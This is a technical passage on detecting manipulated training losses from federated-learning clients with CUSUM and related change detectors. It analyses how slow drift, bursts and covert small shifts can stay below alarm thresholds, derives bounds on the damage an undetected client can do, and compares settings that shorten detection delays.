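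Similar results hold for attacks on intrusion detectors. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, studied a detector that flags any point too far from the mean of earlier ones. The attacker sends points just inside the limit to move the mean towards an attack that the detector would otherwise flag. Nelson and Joseph had shown in 2006 that if the mean covers the whole history, the number of points needed grows exponentially with the distance the mean must move. Kloft and Laskov found that if the mean covers only a fixed number of points, the number needed grows only in proportion to that distance.

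After an alarm, the code for *Page-Hinkley Test for Change Detection* clears both the sum and the running mean before it processes the next value, and Menelaus does the same. This makes sense for adapting a model to new data, but if a server only discards one update and continues, the manipulated loss becomes the new baseline. A client whose loss jumps from 0.50 to 0.70 and stays there would cause one alarm and then look normal. With CUSUM, the server can reset the sum and keep the baseline, so the alarms continue.

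### An exponentially weighted baseline

A running mean over all rounds adapts slowly once the history is long, which causes false alarms if an honest client's data change. A common alternative, described in MOA's *Dealing with Change*, a textbook chapter on data streams, is the exponentially weighted moving average. After each round it moves the baseline b a fixed fraction w of the way towards the latest loss:

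b_t = b_(t−1) + w(x_t − b_(t−1))

Let g be the gap between a new loss and the baseline from the round before. If the loss drifts by ρ per round, the next gap is (1 − w)g + ρ, since the baseline closes a fraction w of the old gap and the drift adds ρ. The gap stops changing when wg = ρ, so it settles at ρ/w. If ρ/w is below k, the amount CUSUM subtracts each round, the subtraction always exceeds the gap and the sum stays at zero however long the drift lasts.

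With w = 0.05 and k = 0.5σ, a client can drift by up to kw = 0.025σ per round. Over 200 rounds this amounts to 5σ, enough to double a loss of 0.50, and over 1,000 rounds to 25σ. The following table shows the gap between the loss and each baseline for a drift of 0.02σ per round that begins after 100 honest rounds:

| Rounds of drift | Fixed baseline | Running mean | Exponentially weighted, w = 0.05 |
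|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.50σ | 0.45σ | 0.29σ |
| 50 | 1.00σ | 0.83σ | 0.37σ |
| 100 | 2.00σ | 1.50σ | 0.40σ |
| 200 | 4.00σ | 2.66σ | 0.40σ |

Kloft and Laskov analysed the same kind of baseline, which they called "average-out", and wrote w as 1/n. An attacker who always stays at the permitted distance moves the baseline by the same amount each time, just as the loss here can rise by kw per round. They also showed that if the attacker supplies only part of the data, up to a certain share, the total displacement has a strict upper limit because honest points pull the mean back. This limit does not apply to a baseline computed from one client's own history, because the attacker supplies every value.

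Scatter makes the limit less sharp. A drift of 0.025σ per round keeps the loss about 0.5σ above the baseline. With a fixed baseline, CUSUM detects a lasting shift of that size after 27 rounds on average. The exponentially weighted baseline lengthens the delay because it also rises during chance runs of high losses. An alarm within 200 rounds is still likely, so an attacker must drift more slowly to avoid one. At 0.005σ per round, the gap is only 0.1σ and alarms are not much more frequent than for an honest client, but the loss still rises by 1σ every 200 rounds.

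Lowering w proportionally lowers the drift rate below which the sum stays at zero. At w = 0.01, that limit is 0.005σ per round, but the baseline then takes about 70 rounds to adjust halfway to an honest change. Using the mean of a sliding window as the baseline has the same weakness. With a window of the previous 39 rounds, the gap settles at 20ρ, exactly as with w = 0.05.

Moderate jumps also escape detection. With w = 0.05, a 1σ jump raises the sum to at most 3.2σ, and a longer honest history does not help because the baseline gives old losses almost no weight. A 2σ jump still triggers an alarm in the third round, as it does with a fixed baseline.

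### A fading sum

A fading factor α shrinks the accumulated sum instead of moving the baseline. As shown earlier, this limits the sum to e/(1 − α) for a constant excess e over the allowance. With α = 0.9, a fixed baseline and no scatter, a client can drift to a plateau of 0.9σ without triggering an alarm, compared with 0.5σ for an ordinary CUSUM.

Endless drift still causes an alarm, because the excess keeps rising and the ceiling rises with it. At 0.01σ per round, fading with α = 0.9 lengthens the delay from 78 rounds to 99 with a fixed baseline, and from 140 to about 189 with a running mean that has no honest history. The default α of 0.9999 in CapyMOA and scikit-multiflow makes almost no difference. With an exponentially weighted baseline, slow drift fails to raise the sum even without fading, and fading can only lower it.

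The ceiling depends on how the software applies the factor. The detector in *Drift-Aware RL-based Wavelet Denoising for Network-Traffic Anomaly Detection* tracks the sum's running minimum instead of stopping the sum at zero. With α = 0.9 and δ = 0.5σ, the sum for unmanipulated losses then settles around −5σ. A constant gap g raises it by 10g, so a plateau of 0.4σ lifts it by 4σ. This makes the detector more sensitive, but random scatter alone gives the faded sum a standard deviation of about 2.3σ, so a threshold of 4σ above its lowest value would cause frequent false alarms.

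### Limits on the change from one round to the next

A rule that compares each loss only with the previous one, like the spike rule of Bhaskar and colleagues, in effect resets its baseline every round. If the limit is 10%, for example, a client that raises its loss by just under 10% per round never breaks the rule, but after 20 rounds its loss is 1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 times as high. A loss of 0.50 becomes about 3.4, or 29σ above the original baseline. A client can also lower its loss by almost 88% over the same period without breaking the rule.

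An honest client would break such a tight limit no more than once in about 340 rounds only if σ were at most 2.4% of the loss. A looser limit permits even faster growth. If a truthfully reported loss grew by almost 10% per round, scatter would push it over the limit quite often. A client that invents its reported values can avoid this by keeping each one just inside the limit.

### Delays compared

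On-off manipulation gains little from these adaptive baselines, as long as each manipulation is large enough, because when the loss alternates between two levels, the full difference appears in the loss history. This is consistent with Hong's finding that every detector missed a sine-wave disturbance, because Hong applied the disturbance to the robots' sensor readings, and it hardly changed the prediction error that the detectors monitored. The disturbance was also far smaller than the linear drift. At a setting of 0.01, the drift could reach 7 by the end of an episode, while the wave never exceeded 0.01.

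The table gives the approximate number of rounds until an alarm for losses without scatter. The on-off manipulation alternates two rounds at 2σ with two honest rounds, as in the running example. "None" means the manipulation never causes an alarm on its own. With scatter, an alarm will still come eventually, but for a low plateau it can take almost as long as a false alarm for an honest client. The last row assumes a baseline of 0.50 and a σ of 0.10.

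| Detector | Jump of 1σ | On-off, 2σ | Endless drift, 0.01σ per round | Drift to a plateau of 0.3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, fixed baseline | 9 | 6 | 78 | None |
| CUSUM, fixed baseline, fading with α = 0.9 | 16 | 10 | 99 | None |
| Page-Hinkley, 100 honest rounds first | 9 | 6 | 96 | None |
| Page-Hinkley, 20 honest rounds first | None | 10 | 123 | None |
| CUSUM, exponentially weighted baseline, w = 0.05 | None | 6 | None | None |
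| 10% limit on the change per round | 1 | 1 | None | None |

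## What a silent CUSUM guarantees

With a fixed baseline, CUSUM never raises an alarm for a smooth drift that levels off at 0.3σ. But the absence of an alarm still limits how far the losses can have exceeded the baseline in total. This limit follows from the detector's arithmetic and requires no assumptions about the attacker.

### The bound and its proof

CUSUM's sum S_t is the larger of zero and S_(t−1) + x_t − baseline − k. In every round, therefore,

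S_t ≥ S_(t−1) + (x_t − baseline) − k

If we add this up over n consecutive rounds, the intermediate sums cancel, which leaves

S_end − S_start ≥ total excess − kn

Here the total excess is the sum of x_t − baseline over the n rounds, and S_start is the sum just before they begin. S_start is never negative, and without an alarm S_end is at most h. It follows that

total excess ≤ h + kn

With k = 0.5σ and h = 4σ, if a client has caused no alarm in 200 rounds, its losses have exceeded the baseline by at most 200k + h = 104σ in total, or an average of 0.52σ per round. In the running example (baseline 0.50, σ = 0.10), its average loss was at most 0.552.

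The proof holds even if the losses are skewed or correlated between rounds, though either would make the detector's false-alarm rate unreliable. The bound also cannot be tightened. CUSUM's sum is the largest total over all possible starting rounds, so a series that stays within the limit over every stretch of rounds never causes an alarm.

The table gives the largest average excess per round for stretches of different lengths:

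| Rounds without an alarm | h = 4σ | h = 9.65σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.50σ | 10.15σ |
| 10 | 0.90σ | 1.47σ |
| 50 | 0.58σ | 0.69σ |
| 200 | 0.52σ | 0.55σ |
| 1,000 | 0.50σ | 0.51σ |

Over long stretches, the threshold h hardly matters, and the per-round limit approaches the allowance k. A server can therefore raise h enough to make false alarms almost 300 times rarer and still have nearly the same guarantee over 200 rounds. Lowering the allowance has a much larger effect. Setting k = 0.25σ and h = 6.52σ gives about the same ARL0 as k = 0.5σ and h = 4σ, but reduces the total limit over 200 rounds from 104σ to 56.5σ. The limit is looser only for stretches of up to ten rounds.

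An error in the baseline adds to the bound in every round. If the offset is too high by 0.22σ, the standard error after 20 clean rounds, the bound rises by 45σ over 200 rounds.

If the baseline moves, the bound limits only the loss's excess over that baseline, so a silent CUSUM does not guarantee that the loss stays within any fixed range.

### Invented losses and noisy losses

The bound applies to the recorded loss, whoever produced it. If a client invents its reported loss, the whole excess can be manipulation. The client can stay within the limit indefinitely, and further monitoring with the same settings will not expose it.

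If the manipulation instead adds to a loss that still varies randomly, such as a truthful report or a server-measured loss, the client cannot be sure of staying within the limit. If it raises the average by 0.5σ, the chance of 200 rounds without an alarm is about one in 8,000 at h = 4σ and about 15% at h = 9.65σ. For a 50% chance at the higher threshold, the client must keep its average shift to about 0.4σ, whereas a client that invents its losses can average 0.55σ with no risk of an alarm.

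Scatter also makes the bound less precise as a limit on manipulation. The sum of 200 independent honest deviations has a standard deviation of about 14σ. A client whose honest losses happened to be low could therefore have manipulated them by somewhat more than 104σ in total without triggering an alarm.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid*, Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang (2018) make the same distinction for attacks on electricity meters. They write that an attacker can control CUSUM's sum only on average, because measurements are random.

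### What control engineers found

Engineers studied undetected manipulation in industrial plants well before anyone studied it in training losses. A plant's controller receives sensor readings and compares them with the predictions of a physical model. The difference, called the residual, corresponds to a training loss minus its baseline. An attacker who falsifies the readings can make the controller steer the plant away from its proper state.

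Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, compared CUSUM with a chi-squared detector, which judges each time step separately. Both use the squared size of the residual, scaled by its normal variation. The chi-squared detector raises an alarm when this value exceeds a threshold α. CUSUM adds the values up over time, subtracting an allowance b at each step. With m sensors, the value averages m when nothing is wrong, so b must be larger than m to keep the sum from growing in normal operation.

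They considered an attacker who knows the whole system, cancels the sensor noise and never causes an alarm. Under the chi-squared detector, this attacker can hold the squared residual at α indefinitely. Under CUSUM, it can hold the value only at b. The permitted residuals are the square roots of these values, and in a linear system the bound on the resulting error is proportional to the residual. In the long run, the two error bounds therefore have the ratio

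√(α/b)

CUSUM's threshold has no long-run effect, and almost none in the table above. It affects only the first step of the attack, and in a stable plant the effect of that step dies away.

For two sensors and false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, Murguia and Ruths state that the error bound is at least twice as large under the chi-squared detector as under CUSUM. Their formula for the ratio, √(α/b), gives between 1.5 and 2.1, with α between 4.60 and 9.21 and b close to 2. The ratio would exceed two over the whole range only without the square root. In their simulation of a chemical reactor with three sensors, the ratio was 1.28, partly because they set b to twice its minimum.

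CUSUM's advantage grows as false alarms become rarer. At one false alarm per 100,000 steps, the formula gives a ratio of about 3.4 for two sensors, because α has to rise while b can stay unchanged. A loss monitor can do even better by not squaring the deviation. For a single loss, the squared version needs an allowance above 1, which permits a steady excess of just over 1σ. The ordinary one-sided CUSUM with k = 0.5σ permits about half that.

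To use the full bound from the first step, the attacker must know the current value of CUSUM's sum. Murguia and Ruths call this a strong assumption, since the plant does not transmit that value. A federated client has an advantage because it knows every loss it has reported. But if the server subtracts the median of all clients' losses, the client also needs the other clients' losses to calculate its sum exactly.

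### Measuring the damage an undetected attacker can do

The usual way to evaluate a detector is to plot its detection rate against its false-alarm rate. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues pointed out that this fails against an attacker who adapts to every threshold, because the detection rate is then zero by definition, however good the detector is. They proposed measuring the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attacker can cause, and plotting it against the average time between false alarms. For the same average time between false alarms, the better detector permits a smaller deviation.

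The h + kn bound provides such a comparison for loss histories, if we measure damage by the excess loss. The table shows the largest average excess per round over 200 silent rounds:

| Detector | ARL0 about 338 | ARL0 about 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on single rounds | 2.75σ | 4.26σ |
| CUSUM, k = 0.5σ | 0.52σ | 0.55σ |
| CUSUM, k = 0.25σ | 0.28σ | 0.34σ |

With the lower allowance in the last row, a 1σ jump takes about 24 rounds to detect instead of 20, because an ARL0 of 100,000 requires a threshold of about 17.7σ.

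Urbina and colleagues tested their measure on a room-sized water treatment plant. In one experiment, the attacker falsified the level sensor of a tank that would overflow if the true level rose 0.3 metres above the reported one. With a test on single readings, an undetected attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the operator accepted very frequent false alarms. A CUSUM that averaged 170 minutes between false alarms prevented any spill. That average is a rough estimate because the run without attacks lasted only eight hours, enough for about three false alarms.

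CUSUM also limited the damage better on data from a large American water utility and in simulations of a power grid. The test on single readings did better only in a grid setting with a false alarm about every two or three seconds.

The quality of the predictions mattered at least as much as the choice of detector. In the grid simulations, a model that included the control commands reduced the possible frequency deviation by an order of magnitude compared with one that used only past readings. On the utility's data, Urbina and colleagues limited the damage further by predicting each signal partly from another that closely tracked it, assuming that the attacker controlled only one of the two. Subtracting the median of all clients' losses relies on the same principle.

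*Worst-Case Impact Assessment of Multi-Alarm Stealth Attacks Against Control Systems* (Gualandi and Papadopoulos, 2023) expresses the damage as a share of what the attacker could do with no detector. Gualandi and Papadopoulos simulated a mass on a damped spring, with a CUSUM monitoring its position sensor. When ARL0 exceeded 150 samples, the attacker could still do more than 20% of that damage. Reducing this to 10% required an ARL0 below 60 samples. They lengthened the attack as they increased ARL0, so the higher threshold may not explain the whole difference.

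An operator who expects such frequent false alarms cannot treat every alarm as an attack, so Gualandi and Papadopoulos also simulated an attacker who causes alarms about as often as ordinary noise does. With an ARL0 of 30 samples, this attacker displaced the mass by 15.45 units, compared with 14.4 for one who caused no alarms. A bound that assumes the attacker causes no alarms can therefore understate the damage.

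The loss bound is easy to extend to this case. Suppose that the server discards the update from every round with an alarm and resets the sum to zero. If a client causes a alarms in n rounds, they divide the remaining rounds into at most a + 1 silent stretches, and the total excess in these is at most

(a + 1)h + k(n − a)

One alarm in 200 rounds raises the limit from 104σ to 107.5σ, and 20 alarms raise it to 174σ. If the server keeps the updates from rounds with alarms, there is no limit, because a single loss can exceed the threshold by any amount.

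### Intermittent manipulation

The bound limits the total excess but not how a client distributes it over time. Kurt and colleagues argue that intermittent attacks can be especially effective when an operator wants false alarms to be rare, because that requires a high threshold.

In a loss history, for example, a manipulation of 2σ raises the sum by 1.5σ per round. If the sum starts at zero and the losses have no scatter, a burst can last two rounds before an alarm at h = 4σ and six rounds at h = 9.65σ. But if the client's losses return to the baseline between bursts, the sum falls by 0.5σ per honest round, so over a long period the client can cheat in at most a quarter of the rounds at either threshold. Kurt and colleagues derive a similar limit, also independent of the threshold, for a general CUSUM. For normally distributed losses and the shift that the detector targets, their limit is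 half of the rounds.

They also simulated an intermittent attack on a standard test grid with 14 nodes. The attack was active in one of every four time steps, and they counted it as missed if no alarm came within 50 steps. Adding a test on single time steps to their CUSUM substantially reduced the share of missed attacks when false alarms were rare, but made almost no difference when false alarms were frequent. This fits their argument, although they did not prove in general that a high threshold favours intermittent attackers.

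If harm is proportional to the total excess, an attacker does no more harm by concentrating it in bursts. Bursts can help the attacker when the server reacts only to large values. Suppose a server selects the 10% of its clients with the highest losses. If losses are normally distributed, a client needs an excess of about 1.28σ to be selected. A constant excess of 0.52σ would never be enough, but the same total concentrated in fewer rounds could be.

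### From excess loss to harm

Control engineers can turn a limit on the residual into a limit on damage because they have a model of the plant. In the simplest case, a fraction F of the current error remains at the next time step, and the falsified reading adds at most p. The error then never exceeds

p/(1 − F)

With F = 0.8, for example, the limit is 5p. Murguia and Ruths use the matrix version of this argument, which requires a stable plant. If F were 1 or more, small undetected pushes could add up to an unlimited error. The 2025 review *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* still lists the largest deviation a hidden attacker can cause under a CUSUM as one of the field's security measures. It says one published bound on such damage may be loose.

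For training, the bound on the loss still holds, but no physical model translates it into harm. The harm depends first on how the server uses the loss. Suppose 99 honest clients have an average loss of 0.50, and one client reports the 0.552 that 200 silent rounds permit. Under plain federated averaging, this false report has no effect. If the server weighted clients in proportion to their loss, the client's weight would rise from 1.00% to 1.10%. But under a method like AFL, which optimises for the worst-off client, the same excess could eventually direct most of the training towards this client's data.

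The power-grid simulations by Urbina and colleagues offer a parallel, with the attacker manipulating the equipment itself instead of a sensor. The frequency stayed wrong under a simple controller. When the controller also corrected accumulated errors, the deviation could be large at first but eventually disappeared.

When the update is corrupt, as with a backdoor, the damage can be serious even if the total excess is near zero. Honest clients' updates may pull the shared model back towards its proper state, much as F < 1 does in a stable plant, but the strength of this pull depends on the model, the data and the stage of training, and it can't be inferred from the loss history.

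A server operator could estimate the relationship by simulating training with manipulations that stay within the bound and recording the worst harm at each ARL0. Urbina and colleagues let the system's designer choose the measure of damage, which in federated learning might be the fall in test accuracy or the success rate of a backdoor. The simulation results would apply only to the manipulations tried and to similar models, data and aggregation rules, whereas the bound h + kn holds for any loss history.

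## The attacker who knows the false-alarm limit

A client whose losses still vary at random always risks an alarm, but it can choose how far to shift them. A smaller shift takes longer to detect but achieves less in each round, and the best size depends on γ, the shortest average time to a false alarm that the server accepts. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) analyses an attacker who knows γ and chooses a constant shift μ based on it.

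The idea comes from covert communication, in which a sender hides a radio signal in background noise. Under the square root law, a basic result in that field, the number of bits a sender can hide in n uses of a noisy channel grows at most in proportion to √n. Most of that research assumed that the listener collects all the data before deciding whether anyone is transmitting. *LPD Communication* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) instead lets the listener run CUSUM or a similar test in real time, without knowing when the transmission might start. Similarly, a server that monitors a client's losses has to test them as they arrive, without knowing when manipulation might start.

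### Formulas for the false-alarm time and the delay

Ramtin and colleagues replace separate rounds with continuous time, as the derivation of Siegmund's formula does. The running total of honest deviations becomes a continuous random path, called a Brownian motion, and the manipulation makes it drift upward by μ per round, where μ is the shift in units of σ. For a CUSUM tuned to exactly this shift, with k = μ/2, two formulas hold exactly:

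ARL0 = (2/μ²)(e^h − h − 1)

delay = (2/μ²)(e^(−h) + h − 1)

Here h is the threshold for the summed log-likelihood ratios, and dividing it by μ gives the threshold in units of σ. Siegmund's approximation reduces to the same two formulas when k = μ/2, apart from its correction for separate rounds. The formulas are also accurate for real rounds when the shift is small. For a 1σ shift and an ARL0 of 931 rounds, they give a delay of 10.3 rounds, compared with 10.4 in the SAS manual.

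The delay for a given γ is found by setting ARL0 equal to γ, solving the first formula for h and substituting h into the second. With γ = 1,000 and μ = 0.1, the first formula becomes e^h − h − 1 = 5, so h is 2.09. The second then gives 200 × (0.124 + 2.09 − 1), or about 243 rounds. In the running example, this attacker raises its average loss from 0.50 to 0.51.

### Three regimes

Setting ARL0 to γ gives e^h − h − 1 = γμ²/2, so h depends only on the product γμ². The delay as a fraction of γ depends only on this product too. Ramtin and colleagues distinguish three cases, according to what happens to γμ² as the server makes false alarms rarer and the attacker adjusts its shift:

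| γμ² | Delay for large γ |
|---|---|
| grows without limit | about (2/μ²) log(γμ²) |
| approaches a positive constant | a fixed fraction of γ |
| approaches zero | approaches γ |

If μ stays fixed as γ grows, Lorden's law applies and the delay grows only with log γ. If μ shrinks in proportion to 1/√γ, the delay grows in proportion to γ. The delay is then about 6% of γ when γμ² is 100, 24% when it is 10 and 56% when it is 1. If μ shrinks faster than 1/√γ, an alarm takes almost as long for the attacker as for an honest client.

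An attacker is covert in the second and third cases. The √γ arises because the sum of honest deviations over γ rounds has a standard deviation of √γ, in units of σ, while the manipulation adds μγ. If μ is 1/√γ, the manipulation adds only one standard deviation to the sum, and the detector has little chance of distinguishing it from honest scatter.

The logarithmic expression in the first row is only a rough approximation at realistic values of γ. For γ = 1,000 and μ = 0.2, it gives 184 rounds, while the exact formulas give 111.

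In their 2026 paper on discrete time, Ramtin and colleagues proved that the same regimes hold for separate observations. This case has no exact formulas because the sum jumps past the threshold by a varying amount. They showed that this overshoot disappears as the shift shrinks, since each round then moves the sum very little. They also found that an attacker who raises the variance without changing the mean is covert if the increase, as a fraction of the honest variance, is of order 1/√γ or smaller. For exponentially distributed data, which are skewed and never negative, the attacker is covert if it changes the mean by a fraction of order 1/√γ or less, so the square root does not depend on losses being normal.

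### What patience earns

Ramtin and colleagues define damage as μ times the average delay. For a loss history, this is the total excess loss up to the alarm, the same quantity that the bound h + kn limits. The following table applies their formulas to γ = 1,000, with the detector retuned for each shift:

| Shift μ | γμ² | Delay (rounds) | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 1,000 | 10 | 10σ |
| 0.5σ | 250 | 31 | 16σ |
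| 0.2σ | 40 | 111 | 22σ |
| 0.1σ | 10 | 243 | 24σ |
| 0.032σ | 1 | 564 | 18σ |
| 0.0056σ | 0.03 | 891 | 5σ |

By cutting its shift from 1σ to 0.1σ, the attacker goes undetected for 23 times as long but does only 2.3 times as much damage, which is the most it can gain over a 1σ jump at this γ. With an even smaller shift, it goes undetected for longer but does less damage. *Covert Bayesian Quickest Change Detection* (2026) is one paper that confuses delay with damage. Its summary of this research equates maximum damage with a delay of the same order as the time to a false alarm. In the last row of the table, the delay is 89% of γ, yet the attacker does half as much damage as with the jump.

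The damage has a peak because the delay cannot exceed γ. For a very small shift μ, the delay is close to γ, so the damage is about μγ and grows with the shift. For large shifts, the delay falls roughly as 1/μ², so the damage falls roughly as 1/μ. The expressions μγ and 1/μ both equal √γ at μ = 1/√γ, so the peak is at a shift of order 1/√γ, with damage of order √γ.

The exact formulas give a best shift of about 3.3/√γ, a delay at that shift of about 0.23γ, and damage of about 0.77√γ.

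| γ | Best shift | Delay (rounds) | Damage | Damage of a 1σ jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 338 | 0.18σ | 79 | 14σ | 8σ |
| 1,000 | 0.10σ | 233 | 24σ | 10σ |
| 10,000 | 0.033σ | 2,330 | 77σ | 15σ |
| 100,000 | 0.010σ | 23,300 | 243σ | 20σ |

An attacker gains more from patience when false alarms are rare, because the damage from a jump grows only with log γ. At γ = 100,000, a patient attacker does 12 times as much damage as one who jumps, but needs 23,300 rounds.

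Keeping γ secret would not help the server much, because damage falls slowly as the shift moves away from its best value. If the true γ is 1,000 and the attacker thinks it is 4,000 or 250, the attacker chooses half or twice the best shift and does only about 10% less damage.

The result depends more on how harm grows with the shift. Ramtin and colleagues also consider harm per round that is proportional to other powers of μ. If it is proportional to √μ, for example, the largest total grows as γ^(3/4), so patience helps the attacker more. If harm is proportional to μ², which their theorem excludes, patience does not help at all, by the continuous-time formulas. At γ = 1,000, the 1σ jump would then do about four times as much harm as the 0.1σ shift. A server that weights clients in proportion to their loss is close to the linear case. A patient attacker can do much less harm to a server that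 ignores small differences, for instance because it selects only the clients with the highest losses.

### Runs that end before the alarm

An attacker only needs to avoid triggering an alarm until training ends. Huang and colleagues define a transmission as covert if it is likely to end before the listener raises an alarm, and they choose its power and duration together to send as much information as possible.

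In the continuous-time model with γ = 1,000, an attacker using the 0.1σ shift has an 84% chance of completing 100 rounds without an alarm and a 49% chance of completing 200. An honest client's chance of completing 200 is 88%. The attacker's average delay is 243 rounds, but the chance of reaching 200 is only about even because a few very long waits raise the average. An attacker who completes 200 rounds has added 20σ in total, twice what the 1σ jump adds on average before its alarm.

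### Why a better detector cannot close the gap

CUSUM is optimal by Lorden's criterion, so the delays in these tables are lower bounds on the worst-case delay of any detector that keeps ARL0 at γ or above. A server that meets this condition cannot detect a 0.1σ shift with a shorter worst-case delay by running Page-Hinkley, a neural network or several tests together on the same loss history. CUSUM is also optimal in continuous time for Brownian motion with a constant drift, a proof that *Optimal sequential change-detection for fractional diffusion-type processes* (2011) credits to Shiryaev and Beibel.

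The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, for example, can beat CUSUM under some measures of delay other than the worst case. It adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting rounds instead of keeping only the largest, as CUSUM does. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) reviews this theory, including the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure.

An attacker can do much more damage against a worse detector. If the detector checks each round separately against a limit, with the same γ of 1,000, the best constant shift is about 0.32σ and does about 114σ of damage before the alarm, nearly five times as much as under CUSUM. Huang, Wang and Poor (2021), in *On Covert Communication Against Sequential Change-Point Detection*, similarly found that a radio sender can get more information through against a test on single observations or a moving average than against CUSUM.

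Once the server uses the best detector, it can reduce the damage further only by lowering γ or changing the data it monitors. The largest damage grows with √γ, so to halve it by lowering γ, the server must accept four times as many false alarms.

### Assumptions that favour the server

The calculation assumes the attacker knows γ, but most of its other assumptions favor the server. For example, it assumes the server tunes its detector to the true μ. If the server uses k = 0.5σ instead, at the same γ of 1,000, the attacker's best shift is about 0.13σ and the damage rises from 24σ to about 45σ. With a fixed allowance, damage also no longer grows in proportion to √γ. At γ = 100,000, an attacker facing k = 0.5σ could do about 2,100σ of damage instead of 243σ, although this would take some 36,000 rounds.

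In principle, the server can avoid this loss without knowing μ, by tuning the detector to the attacker's best shift. With k = 0.05σ and h = 19.7σ, ARL0 is again 1,000, and a lasting shift of up to 3σ does at most about 24σ of damage on average. However, the detection delay for a 1σ jump rises from 10 rounds to 21.

Such a small allowance requires a very accurate baseline. After 100 clean rounds, the standard error of a client's estimated offset is still 0.10σ, as large as the shift the server is trying to detect. If the server underestimates an honest client's offset by that much, the average time to a false alarm falls from 1,000 rounds to 243, the same as the average time to an alarm for the attacker. The formulas assume that the server knows the honest level exactly.

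They also assume independent rounds. When neighbouring losses have a correlation of 0.5, their sum varies more, which raises the attacker's largest total by a factor of about 1.7. A better detector would not remove this effect, because correlated rounds contain less information about a constant shift. *Optimal sequential change-detection for fractional diffusion-type processes* extends CUSUM's optimality to some kinds of correlated noise, but the result applies to a test that uses the likelihood ratio of the correlated process, so the server would have to know that process.

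The √γ law also requires that the attacker cannot control the scatter. If an attacker invents its losses, its total is limited only by the bound h + kn. With k = 0.05σ and h = 19.7σ, that bound is almost 70σ over 1,000 rounds.

Finally, the attacker chooses one shift and keeps it. An attacker that can vary its shift, for example by letting it grow, could do at least as well, because it can still choose to keep the shift constant. Ramtin and colleagues mention their earlier work on changing manipulations, in which the attacker does not know γ.

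### One false-alarm budget for many clients

The damage measure includes only damage done before the first alarm, on the assumption that the server then expels the client. A server that expels clients this way needs a larger γ when it has many of them, which lets every attacker do more damage before an alarm.

Ramtin and colleagues do not consider federations, so the size of this effect is inferred from the law for a single series. Suppose a server with N clients wants at most one false alarm per 1,000 rounds in total and divides this allowance equally among them. Each client's γ must then be 1,000N, so by the √γ law the largest damage an attacker can do rises by a factor of √N. With 100 clients, it rises tenfold, from 24σ to 243σ. If several clients attack, each can do up to this much damage.

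The server can regain some sensitivity by counting false alarms differently. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) defines a version of the average run length that measures the expected time until at least η false alarms, instead of until the first. A server that accepts ten false alarms per 1,000 rounds among its 100 clients needs a γ of only 10,000 for each client, which reduces the attacker's largest damage to 77σ.

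In a short training run, the factor √N overstates the effect, because the attacker has no time to use the best shift. The shift that takes an average of 200 rounds to detect is 0.12σ at γ = 1,000 and 0.27σ at γ = 100,000. In a 200-round run, an attacker using that shift avoids an alarm about 40% of the time in both cases. When it does, it has added a total of 24σ in the first case and 54σ in the second. Sharing the false-alarm budget among 100 clients therefore lets an attacker add a little more than twice as much over 200 rounds. The tenfold increase given by √N would require a run of more than 20,000 rounds.

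## Changes that make slow drift easier to catch

The √γ limit applies to a detector tuned to the attacker's shift, with an exactly correct baseline. Most of the detectors discussed so far let through more manipulation than that, because their allowance suits jumps better than drift or because their baseline moves with the client's losses. A server can correct both faults with the data it already has. To do better than the limit, it needs evidence from outside the loss history. Figures without a named source come from the formulas used earlier.

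### A lower allowance

The cheapest change is to lower the allowance k and raise the threshold h so that ARL0 stays the same. The table compares several settings:

| Settings (in σ) | ARL0 | Delay at 0.25σ | Delay at 1σ | Delay for drift of 0.01σ per round, no scatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.5, h = 4 | about 335 | 77 | 8 | 78 |
| k = 0.25, h = 6.52 | about 335 | 59 | 9 | 61 |
| k = 0.5, h = 9.65 | about 100,000 | 1,730 | 20 | 94 |
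| k = 0.25, h = 17.7 | about 100,000 | 356 | 24 | 84 |
| k = 0.125, h = 31 | about 100,000 | 226 | 36 | 91 |

At an ARL0 of 335, halving the allowance shortens the detection delay by 18 rounds for a 0.25σ shift and lengthens it by one round for a 1σ shift. Lowering it further helps little, since even the best allowance for a 0.25σ shift, 0.125σ, would still need 55 rounds. A lower allowance helps much more with the strict threshold that a server needs before it expels clients, cutting the delay from 1,730 rounds to 356. Drift that never stops soon exceeds any of these allowances, so the delay changes by only about ten rounds. A lower allowance therefore mainly helps against an attacker who drifts to a low plateau and stays there.

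A smaller allowance k also makes the test more sensitive to errors in the baseline. Suppose the server sets a client's offset too low by 0.1σ, which is the standard error after 100 clean rounds. An intended ARL0 of 100,000 then falls to about 18,000 with k = 0.5σ, 6,200 with k = 0.25σ and 1,900 with k = 0.125σ. An allowance below 0.25σ therefore makes sense only for clients with long, trusted histories. An attacker can respond with a smaller shift, and the √γ limit then applies.

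### Several charts on one history

A chart with a low allowance can also miss a large, sudden change. With k = 0.125σ and h = 31σ, a client whose sum is at zero can add 31σ to its loss in a single round without triggering an alarm. A second chart can catch these jumps.

Suppose the server runs one CUSUM with k = 0.5σ and another with k = 0.125σ, and raises an alarm when either passes its threshold. To keep the joint ARL0 at about 100,000, it can give each chart an ARL0 of 200,000, which requires thresholds of 10.35σ and 33.8σ. The pair detects a 1σ jump within 21 rounds on average and a 0.25σ shift within 248, faster than a single chart with k = 0.25σ in both cases. It may be slower for shifts in between, taking up to 90 rounds at 0.5σ compared with the single chart's 67. Adding a limit of 4.5σ on single rounds would catch the crudest bursts at once and add only one false alarm per 290,000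 rounds.

To protect electricity grids, Kurt and colleagues run a CUSUM, a test on single time steps and a test on a sliding window, and respond to whichever alarm comes first. The single-step test maximises the chance of catching an attack in its first step, whereas CUSUM minimises the average delay. The researchers note that the combination raises false alarms more often on average than any of its parts. An attacker who knows all the settings has to stay below every test's threshold at once, but can still do so for a long time with a small constant shift.

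### Scores that expect a growing change

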